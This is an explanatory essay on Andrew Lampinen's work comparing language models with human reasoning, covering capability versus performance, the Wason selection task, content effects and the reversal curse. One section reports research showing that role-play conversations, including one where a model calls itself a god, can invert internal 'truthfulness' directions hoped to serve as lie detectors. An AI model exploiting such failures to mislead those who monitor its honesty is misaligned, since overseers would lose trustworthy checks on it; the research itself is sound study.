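# Andrew Lampinen on what language models understand and what they show about human minds

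## Andrew Lampinen and the dispute over language models

Andrew Lampinen is an AI researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and trained as a cognitive psychologist. He studies language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions, and compares them with people. His main thesis is that researchers should test language models as carefully as psychologists should test human subjects. He argues that such tests don't support the claim that a model trained on text cannot understand anything, though they also show that models fall short of people in some ways. The tests also bear on human reasoning, which he thinks is much less like formal logic than many cognitive scientists have supposed.

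### From mathematics to Anthropic

Lampinen took a BA in mathematics and physics at the University of California, Berkeley, and then a PhD in cognitive psychology at Stanford, according to the biography for his Cambridge talk *Grammar, reasoning, learning* (2025). Teaching led him from mathematics and physics to psychology. In a 2026 post on his blog, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, he recalls that when he taught maths classes as an undergraduate, even able students often failed to apply what they knew to a new subject such as calculus, and that different explanations worked for different people.

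He followed this up in his first paper, published in 2018 with the Stanford psychologist James McClelland. Participants worked through examples from basic group theory, the part of algebra that covers clock arithmetic (where nine plus five makes two), and then answered questions about the general rules behind the examples. They scored near chance on the formal questions, and almost nobody drew correct formal inferences consistently. The participants were new to the topic, so the result is weak evidence of what years of practice can do. Lampinen responds that even professional mathematicians publish faulty proofs.

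He finished his dissertation in 2020 and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His Bluesky feed still listed him at DeepMind in November 2025. He was at Anthropic by 7 May 2026, when he lectured to *CS25*, a Stanford seminar course on the type of network behind current language models. Both employers build and sell language models, which readers may want to consider when weighing his claims. Lampinen labels the views in his posts as his own, and in another blog post, *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, he warns that some researchers would "stridently disagree" with almost any claim he makes.

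Lampinen has posted some of his views as threads on Twitter (now X) and Bluesky, including one in July 2025 about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave an early statement of his views in a February 2022 podcast interview, Imbue's *Andrew Lampinen, DeepMind*, which covered symbols, language and what AI can take from psychology. Later sources include the Cambridge talk of March 2025, the Stanford lecture, a July 2026 episode of the Stanford Psychology Podcast, the blog *Infinite Faculty*, and a talk in Osaka in autumn 2026. The experiments are in research papers, many written with McClelland or with colleagues at DeepMind.

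Of these, the Cambridge talk explains his method most plainly. Lampinen proposed borrowing two tools from cognitive science. The first is comparative methods, in which researchers compare the abilities of different systems, as biologists do with species. The second is rational analysis, in which they ask what environment a behaviour would be a sensible adaptation to. For a language model, that environment is its training text. He applied these tools to grammar with nested clauses, logic problems whose subject matter affects the answer, and learning from a prompt.

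### How a language model learns

Training starts with a very large body of text, including much of the web and large collections of books. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts each of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

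Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the answers are already in the text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe the result of an enormous number of these small adjustments as a statistical model of how words and phrases go together. To write, the system picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

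After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, for example on dialogue, so that its output fits what users want. Recent systems also use other methods. Google's entry at the 2025 Olympiad used special reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts, and had extra time to work on each problem, according to The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols, reasoning* (2025).

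A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn from its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt defines a "dorvin" as any blue object with three legs and then describes a blue stool, a capable model can work out that the stool may be a dorvin, even though the word wasn't in its training data. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model no longer has the information once the text is gone.

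Part of the dispute Lampinen described at Cambridge was whether this counts as learning. In the Stanford lecture he treated it as one of two ways a model can take in a fact, the other being further training. Models can generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from information that training has put into the weights, so a model's failure on a test may depend on how it took in the information.

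### Parrots and minds

People on all sides of the dispute accept roughly this account of training. They disagree about what can come out of it.

Many critics hold that a language model only recombines text. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known label in a 2021 conference paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, as a model's choice of each next token is, and a parrot repeats sounds without understanding them. As Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument, a network trained to predict words learns the form of language but not its meaning, because meaning connects words to something other than words. In their example, a person who understands "tickle" can map the word to a sensation, while a model can map it only to other words. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that systems trained on language alone "are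 doomed to a shallow understanding". Another scholar compared the models to libraries, which store human knowledge but to which words like "intelligence" do not apply.

The critics also offer an explanation for why so many people think otherwise. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, convinced some of its users that it understood them, and the tendency to see a mind behind human-sounding text is now called the "Eliza effect". In their view, human intuition is a poor guide to what statistical correlation can do at the scale of these models, so fluent output is weak evidence of understanding.

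The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same case with a vivid example of failure in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. He described giving GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. The mixture is harmless, and Marcus took the answer as typical of the model's unreliability.

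The position has not softened much. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that a model makes mistakes or answers questions, and prefer the term "probabilistic automation systems". They worry that human-like words hide the limits of these products. Applied strictly, though, this rule would rule out psychological tests of models, because those tests require treating a model's outputs as answers.

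Lampinen also disagrees with those who infer a human-like mind from a good test score or a good conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher impressed by Google's dialogue model LaMDA, wrote in 2021 that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Others pointed to benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with names like "general language understanding", on which Google's PaLM often equalled or beat people. Such names are accurate only if a model must understand language to score well.

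Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of why that is unsafe. One benchmark presented a short argument, for instance that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The task was to pick the statement that fitted the argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT, an early Google model, did nearly as well as people. Then researchers found that the presence of certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. This is called shortcut learning, where a model succeeds by relying on an accidental regularity in the test.

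Lampinen judged a similar case less harshly in the Imbue interview. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can rely on texture much more than people do to recognise objects. He attributed this partly to training methods that crop pictures into small pieces, and partly to the photographs, which lack the cartoon lions and varied backgrounds that a child sees. But he added that texture carries real information about those photographs, and that people ignore it "slightly to their detriment". So a high score need not mean that a network works as a person does, and working differently is not in itself a fault.

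A 2022 poll, cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, asked researchers in natural-language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed, even though the question set a low bar by asking only about possibility in principle and allowing any non-trivial sense of understanding.

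Mitchell and Krakauer themselves thought that human understanding rests on concepts, compact mental models of how things cause one another, and that the systems of the time largely lacked them. They left open whether larger models might form such concepts or might reach the same abilities through correlation alone. The second case, they thought, could be called a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They argued that tests made for people could not settle the matter, because a test that fairly indicates a general ability in a person may not do so in a machine.

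Their survey dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT, and models have changed greatly since then. In 2025 several language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 general-purpose models disproved conjectures that had been open for eighty years or more. These included the Jacobian conjecture, on when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind, and the unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Lampinen notes in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that memorised answers cannot explain such results, since there were none to memorise. This rules out the crudest form of the parrot view, but it does not show that a model reaches its results in the way a person would, which is still disputed. In August 2026 the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defended the likeness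 between models and people, using the methods cognitive scientists use to study people, in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026).

### The older quarrel over symbols

The dispute over language models grew out of a dispute in cognitive science about human thought, which began decades before chatbots. Lampinen was already on one side of that older dispute when he started working on language models.

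On the symbolic account, thinking is manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' form, much as a student can solve an equation without knowing what x stands for. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that such manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Programs built on this idea could draw logical inferences, but they ran into the frame problem. Any action has a vast number of possible consequences, and the rules gave no good way to pick out the few that matter.

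Connectionists model thought with networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. McClelland, a leading connectionist, was an editor of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes of 1986. One chapter there dealt with formal reasoning, seemingly the hardest case for a network. It argued that people are not naturally good at logic but are good at seeing patterns, and so they use symbols outside their heads. For example, few people can multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but long multiplication on paper breaks the job into small, familiar pieces of arithmetic. With practice, a person can learn to do some of these steps in their head, without the paper.

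Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that thought is systematic, so anyone who understands "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". They argued that a symbol system guarantees this because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule, but a neural network does not. They concluded that a network could at best serve as the hardware on which a symbol system runs. For years afterwards, many researchers thought neural networks were suited to little besides perception.

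Connectionists answered partly with evidence. Lampinen writes in his post that when experimenters teach adults something new, the adults may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90 percent of the time. Language is also only partly regular, as the English past tense shows, and a network can learn the rule and the exceptions together. Lampinen sides with the connectionists. He lists papers with McClelland from 2017 onwards, including *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*. He regards classical symbol manipulation as a skill that people acquire with effort, and systems of symbols as tools that a mind uses.

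He finds support in the Olympiad results. DeepMind's 2024 system worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It reached silver-medal level, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first. A year later, a DeepMind system that reasoned in ordinary language did better. Lampinen wrote at the time, in a comment The Decoder quoted, that insisting on a symbolic core "gets things precisely backwards about real intelligence". The comparison is suggestive, but the two systems differed in more than their use of Lean, and DeepMind may have used symbolic checkers in training the later one.

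Other cognitive scientists have moved partly away from the symbolic account. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, abilities that had seemed to show that human minds are symbolic. They add that the networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated. Others still defend the symbolic account with new evidence. Kean et al. (2026) scanned the brains of healthy adults and tested the logic of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They found that separate brain systems handle language and logical reasoning, and they suggest that logic may have a "language of thought" of its own. This separation is evidence against the view that human logic grows directly out of language. It is weaker evidence for symbols, because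 a brain system separate from language could still be a connectionist network.

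## What it takes to have a capability

Arguments about whether a language model can reason or understand depend on what it means for a system to be able to do something, which Lampinen discussed in a Twitter thread on 19 March 2023. A capability here means something a system can do reliably enough that its successes aren't just luck, even if it sometimes fails. For example, jugglers sometimes drop a ball, but keeping three balls in the air once by accident doesn't make someone a juggler.

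The definition doesn't set a required success rate, so two people can agree on a model's scores and still disagree about whether it has the capability. Many researchers use the word without defining it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) notes that they credit models with abilities in chemistry, medicine and law, and call some capabilities dangerous or emergent, without examining what a capability is.

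Cognitive scientists have long described this problem by distinguishing competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given test. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition assumes that the system knows anything. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may fail despite having it because of panic. Psychologists allow for both cases in people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying models look almost only for the first, and so discount successes but treat failures as evidence that competence is missing.

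They give an example from grammar. An experimenter can show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or just check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that checking the probabilities often gave better results. The question made the task harder, because the model had to make explicit judgments about grammar as well as track it.

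Limits on computation can hide competence too. One experimental model could repeat an internal processing step as many times as its operators allowed. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars. With a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

### The argument from human failure

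Lampinen's argument about testing has three premises:

1. Critics fault language models for lacking abilities that they presume people to have.
2. People often fail the same tests.
3. Critics do not conclude from those failures that people lack the abilities.

If so, a model's failure counts against it only beside the results of people who took the test under comparable conditions.

The presumption about people appears in the debate over reasoning. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, note that critics often name reliable abstract reasoning as a crucial ability that AI lacks. They trace this criticism to the symbolic account's ideal of reasoning by form alone. People fall well short of that ideal. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated picture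 of human competence. In tests of grammar, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), it could mean expecting near-perfect scores from a network while ignoring people's mistakes.

Comparable conditions matter when comparing people with models, as in Lampinen's Cambridge example of nested grammar, because experimenters often treat the two differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), citing Lampinen's work, points out that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question.

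The argument doesn't show that models have any particular ability, and critics can still point to a task on which matched human participants succeed and a model fails.

### Four cards

The standard example of people failing a reasoning test is the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. Participants see four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the four cards follow the rule.

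The right answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other can break the rule. The D card might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 card might have a D. The F card can't break the rule, since the rule concerns only cards with a D. The 3 card can't break it either, because the rule doesn't say that *only* D cards have a 3.

Most people choose D, but many choose only D or add the 3, and few choose the 7. They check the converse of the rule ("if 3, then D"), which doesn't follow from it, and neglect the contrapositive ("if not 3, then not D"), which does. One explanation is that people pick the cards the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) describes a theory in which people select these matching cards by intuition and possible counterexamples by deliberation.

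In a thread on 13 August 2023, Lampinen said that under 20% of people answer correctly. That agrees with *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017), which pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by whether the rule was abstract, everyday or social. Abstract rules were like the one above. Everyday rules were about things like destinations and means of transport. Social rules were about what people must do, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

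| Cards chosen | Abstract rule | Everyday rule | Social rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

*For everyday and social rules, the letters and numbers stand for the cards in the same logical positions.*

These percentages cover only the four selections that the early studies reported, so the share of all participants who answered correctly is lower. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues set out in full, 20 of 351 people (about 6%) chose D and 7.

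Training in mathematics helps less with the selection task than one might expect. In *Mathematicians and the Selection Task*, Inglis and Simpson (2004) tested mathematics undergraduates and staff, and used history undergraduates to represent the general population. Lampinen and colleagues report that both groups of mathematicians scored below 50%. Changing the task's subject matter can help much more. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, and 75% solved the task, according to Nautilus.

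This is good evidence that people often fail tests of abilities that critics presume they have. It is less clear why they fail. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called that number embarrassing for their field. According to some of these theories, people fail partly because they take the rule to run in both directions. If so, they may be reasoning soundly about a rule the experimenter didn't intend. Psychologists take such possibilities seriously before concluding that someone can't reason, and Lampinen asks for the same care with models.

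### Why one prompt tests little

A model can also misread a task, and a tester who uses a single prompt can't tell whether that has happened. Lampinen and colleagues write that training "blends many tasks into a homogeneous soup", and clear instructions don't always improve a model's answers. Examples of wrong answers often help people, who see them as warnings, but they tend to make models' answers worse, presumably because the model treats giving wrong answers as part of the task.

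The scoring method also matters. When the same researchers asked models whether short arguments were logically valid, several models called every argument valid under one scoring method. Removing the instructions from the prompt reduced that bias. The pattern the researchers were looking for largely persisted through such changes, which is a reason to trust it more than a result from one prompt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *AI Model Evaluation* cites Lampinen for the point that such choices can lead to drastically different conclusions about what a model can do.

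Chance also affects whether a model answers correctly, because it picks each token according to probabilities. Lennart Meincke, who studies prompting at the Wharton School, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that a model may answer a hard question correctly only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. A single attempt could therefore make the model look either able or unable to answer the question.

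In June 2023 Lampinen gave a more basic reason for caution, in a thread describing language models as conditional predictors that play the role set by the context. The probability of each next token depends on all the text before it, so careful answers are likely to follow text that reads like a careful textbook. After text that reads like a confused child's homework, a mistake may be the best prediction, even when the model could produce the right answer in another context.

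Later tests suggest that roles lower performance more easily than they raise it. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that expert roles did not make answers more accurate, although guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have advised users to assign them. Asking a model to respond like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six models tested. This fits the account of models as conditional predictors, since a role can keep a model from using information it has but can't supply information that training left out.

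### When a conversation changes what counts as fact

If context sets a role, it might change a model's internal processing as well as its words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for this effect inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. For each token of text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier researchers had found directions in this space that tend to separate true statements from false ones, and had hoped to use them as a kind of lie detector.

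The team wrote yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They gave the model each question once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the model's internal numbers at that word. They then fitted a statistical classifier to 90% of the generic questions to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers, and kept the rest for checking.

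To measure the separation, they used a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. The margin is positive when the factual answers lie further towards the "factual" side than the non-factual ones, and negative when the order is reversed.

Such a measure can easily mislead, as a first trial showed. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin turned negative. The direction had apparently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So the researchers refitted the classifier with opposite-day examples included, to find a direction that tracked the facts in both settings.

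They then fed the model two existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic turned negative. Accuracy on general facts fell from 99% with no conversation to 95% after either one, while accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions.

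A tester who saw only the end of the chakra conversation might conclude that the model had no accurate information about chakras, but the same weights had produced mostly correct answers without that conversation. The researchers favour role play as the explanation over a lasting change in knowledge or belief. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect, even when they were about a model becoming conscious. A live conversation with Gemma produced much the same change as the replayed one.

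These findings make it unwise to take a model's statements about itself at face value. If a model claims to be conscious at the end of a long conversation about consciousness, the claim may mainly reflect that conversation. Looking inside the model won't settle whether the claim is true, because a detector built on the "factual" direction could classify it as true. A denial at the start of a new chat is also weak evidence, because developers train models to play the part of an assistant. The experiment can't show whether Gemma is conscious. The team scored denial as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute, and used the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

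The researchers tested few conversations and did not establish that the representations cause the answers. The effect was somewhat weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and slight in one with 4 billion. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a separate group, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), studied three families of models and also found that a conversation's history shapes later answers. This effect correlated strongly with the consistency of the models' internal states.

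### Tests made for people

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has expanded on the warning in her survey with Krakauer. She argues that tests made for people rest on assumptions that fail for machines. One such assumption is that the test-taker hasn't memorised a huge store of similar questions. A model may have done so, or may take a shortcut, as BERT did. Mitchell made this argument in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

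Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell's group found a milder version of this problem in recent models. They gave three reasoning models visual puzzles encoded as numbers and asked for the rule behind each answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

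Mitchell's objection applies to the step from Lampinen's three premises to his conclusion, not to the premises themselves. Even if a person and a model take a test under the same conditions, their scores may not measure the same thing. Lampinen can reply that memorised answers and shortcuts explain why a model might pass without the ability, while his argument is about what to conclude when a model fails. Besides, if a test measures something different in a machine, a low score is as hard to interpret as a high one.

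Mitchell largely accepts that last point. One of her six proposed principles is to separate performance from competence. The others are to watch for one's own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, and study errors and negative results. She illustrates the difference between competence and performance with babies. Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't understand that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Many later psychologists replied that the infants may understand this but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements.

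Some researchers would go further and stop scoring machines on human tests altogether, as Heaven (2023) reported in *Large language models aren't people*, in MIT Technology Review. Laura Weidinger, then Lampinen's colleague at Google DeepMind, told Heaven that psychological tests for humans "rely on many assumptions that may not hold for large language models". The proposal to drop these tests undercuts the first premise, because it gives up human abilities as the standard for faulting models. Lampinen can answer that critics who say a model lacks the reasoning people have are already comparing it with people, and need human results to support the comparison. His argument doesn't rule out studying models on their own terms, without such a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf suggest a middle course, in which researchers use human abilities to decide where to start looking, but not to define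 what counts as an ability.

Brittleness is a harder problem. Heaven writes that people who do well on one test usually do well on a similar one, while a small change to a test can take a model from an A to an F. This would count against models, since a capability requires reliability. Lampinen can partly reply with the Wason results, which show that people's scores also change a great deal when the subject changes but the logic stays the same.

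That reply fails when people cope with the change and models don't. In 2023 the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis then shuffled the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. By Lampinen's own standard, this failure counts against those models.

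Webb's team answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Such replies risk excusing any failure by pointing to some extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf therefore accept the excuse only if the demand lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition here by giving a model a tool for counting. If it still fails the shuffled puzzles, difficulty with counting was not what lowered its performance.

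## What models' reasoning suggests about human minds

Language models reproduce much of the pattern in people's logical mistakes, and Lampinen treats this as evidence about people as well as models. His main study concerns content effects, the tendency to reason more accurately when the subject matter of a problem supports the logically correct answer. The first version tested only models, but in 2023 the team gave the same kinds of problems to people. They published the comparison in PNAS Nexus as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

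One of their examples starts from two premises: all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers could all be readers who aren't students, but many people accept that conclusion. If the second premise is instead "some people who read are professors", the conclusion becomes that some students are professors. This argument has the same form and the same flaw, yet people are much less likely to call it valid, since the conclusion sounds wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and two colleagues reported that participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

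### Three tests of logic

Classic puzzles of this kind are all over the web, so a model may have trained on the answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore wrote new problems that varied the content but kept the logic fixed. Some statements agreed with common belief (ants are smaller than whales), some contradicted it (whales are smaller than ants), and some used invented words (kleegs are smaller than feps).

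The easiest of the three tasks was a one-step inference: if puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles? The right answer is "smaller", although real seas are bigger. In the next task, participants judged whether arguments like the one about students were valid. The last was the Wason selection task, with realistic rules (passengers travelling abroad must have shown a passport), arbitrary rules (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion) or nonsense rules.

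The team recruited 625 people online in the UK and gave each one problem from each task. Because scores on the Wason task were low, they recruited 360 more people for that task and offered a 50p bonus for a correct answer. They also tested five models: DeepMind's Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 tuned to follow instructions (Flan-PaLM 2), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The models didn't write out answers. The researchers read off the probability each model gave to each possible answer, and for the two harder tasks they corrected for how likely the wording was in any case:

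score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | baseline context)

The answer with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

People and models mostly got the one-step inferences right, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. On the syllogisms, content strongly affected people and all five models. Most of this effect came from accepting arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. People and models answered "invalid" more often when the conclusion was unbelievable, but in these cases people's and most models' answers depended more on whether the argument was actually valid. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied mainly on believability.

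On the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a guess had a one-in-six chance of being right. Overall, people did not reliably do better than chance, and the bonus made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people and benefited more from realistic rules, although this benefit fell just short of statistical significance for two of the five models. Outperforming these participants is a weak result, because they did poorly and the researchers had no data on their education.

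In the two easier tasks, models also tended to get wrong the same individual problems that people often got wrong, even after the researchers allowed for the type of content. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the gap in log-probability between its top two answers. Raw probabilities of 90% and 10% give a gap of about 2.2, while 55% and 45% give only 0.2. Models tended to be more confident on the problems that people answered faster. This link was clear for one-step inferences, only just significant for syllogisms, and absent for the Wason task.

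All five models are now outdated, and language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so this study's accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. But content effects may persist even when accuracy improves. On the one-step inferences, where accuracy was too high to reveal an effect, the models were still less confident when the correct conclusion contradicted common belief. A fair test of newer models would therefore need harder problems or a measure of confidence.

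People with more formal education tend to be better at logical reasoning, although it is hard to show that education is the cause. In the same study, Lampinen and colleagues proposed that models trained to reason logically, and to check and correct their own work, might reason more like formally educated people. Developers have since trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, and the models have become much better at mathematics. This fits the proposal, but it doesn't show that people's logical reasoning develops the same way.

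### From models to people

Psychologists have often explained content effects one task at a time. Leda Cosmides, for instance, argued in 1989 that natural selection gave people special mechanisms for reasoning about social exchange, which would explain why they do well on Wason problems about social rules. But such a mechanism would not explain the effect involving students and professors. Language models showed both effects after training on text, though nobody built either one in. Lampinen and colleagues infer that a more general explanation is possible, in which content effects come from learning about a world where some things are more plausible than others.

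If learning alone can produce the effects, then a special mechanism is not necessary for them, and the effects do not prove that people have one. People might still have one, since different processes can produce the same behaviour.

The researchers apply similar reasoning to the popular idea that people have two systems of thought, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and logical. That idea was originally based partly on belief bias and the Wason task. Yet a single network can give both kinds of answer. On the one-step inferences, Chinchilla went from strongly biased to nearly perfect after a few worked examples in its prompt. So a system may not need a separate symbolic part to override a tempting answer. The researchers concede that the human brain seems to do this overriding largely outside its language areas, which fits the finding by Kean and colleagues that language and logic use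 separate brain systems. Experiments on the models can show that one network is enough to produce the behaviour, but they can't show that the brain works that way.

One objection is that similar errors can have different causes, and the Wason results partly support it. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models made this error less often than people did, but more often chose the card that failed the rule's "if" part and so could not break the rule. Some of this difference depended on a scoring correction, without which some models' errors looked more like people's. The item-by-item correlations and response times make pure coincidence unlikely, but they don't show that models and people reason in the same way. An odd or rare word, for example, could both slow a reader down and lower a model's confidence.

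A more serious worry is that the models copied the errors from their training text, which includes many bad human arguments. If so, they reflect human error without explaining it. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also suggest that models may rely on plausibility because most text describes believable situations, so plausibility helps predict text, much as it helps people draw quick conclusions in everyday life. They add that people may also acquire the bias partly by imitation, since they learn from one another. But imitation can't fully explain the human bias, because somebody had to make the errors before anyone could copy them. An experiment could separate the two explanations for the models' bias by removing faulty arguments from the training text while keeping the facts. The researchers call for experiments of this general kind but did not run one.

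Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their results don't show that a child's experience would produce the same effects. Children have other sources of information, including sight, touch and conversation. Lampinen and colleagues note that people can imagine turning the cards over, and sometimes use gestures to help themselves reason. Still, the need for so much text suggests that models learn differently from people, and Lampinen looks for one such difference in later work.

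### Facts that work in one direction

A model trained further on the sentence "B's mother is A" may fail when asked who A's son is. A paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues calls this failure the reversal curse. The same model answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information in both. For finetuning, they trained the model further on the documents. For in-context learning, they put all the documents in the prompt where possible, and used a sample for the largest sets.

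One test used Berglund's descriptions of invented celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington, the director of" an imaginary film. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the right name out of four. Gemini was nearly perfect when the documents were in its prompt. After finetuning on them, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It picked celebrities whose names had followed a description in training, whatever the description in the question. Finetuning had taught it which names come at the end of a sentence, but it had not connected the description in the question to the right person.

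The gap between prompting and finetuning was smaller in other tests. When the researchers used made-up words in simple comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), prompting still worked better, but by less. They also made up facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and spread them over 2,200 short documents. Here finetuning alone led to some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also use related facts to reach the answer. For instance, reading that eagles have wings helps to connect eagles with birds. Both methods did poorly on categories with only one fact in the documents.

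The researchers then prompted a model to write out reversals and other consequences of the training documents, and added these to the finetuning data. With these additions, finetuning matched in-context learning and often did better. The added sentences stated what the documents had only implied, without adding new information. The researchers compare this to people learning something by thinking it over. They tested only one, now-old model, though others had seen several models show the reversal curse after training and succeed when the information was in the prompt.

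Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connected this failure to a much older finding about rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water in a maze. If it is hungry when put back in the maze, it heads straight for the food. It learned where the food was before it needed to know, which psychologists call latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly lack this ability. Training encodes a fact in a form suited to the task at hand, and the system may fail to use that fact in a sufficiently different task.

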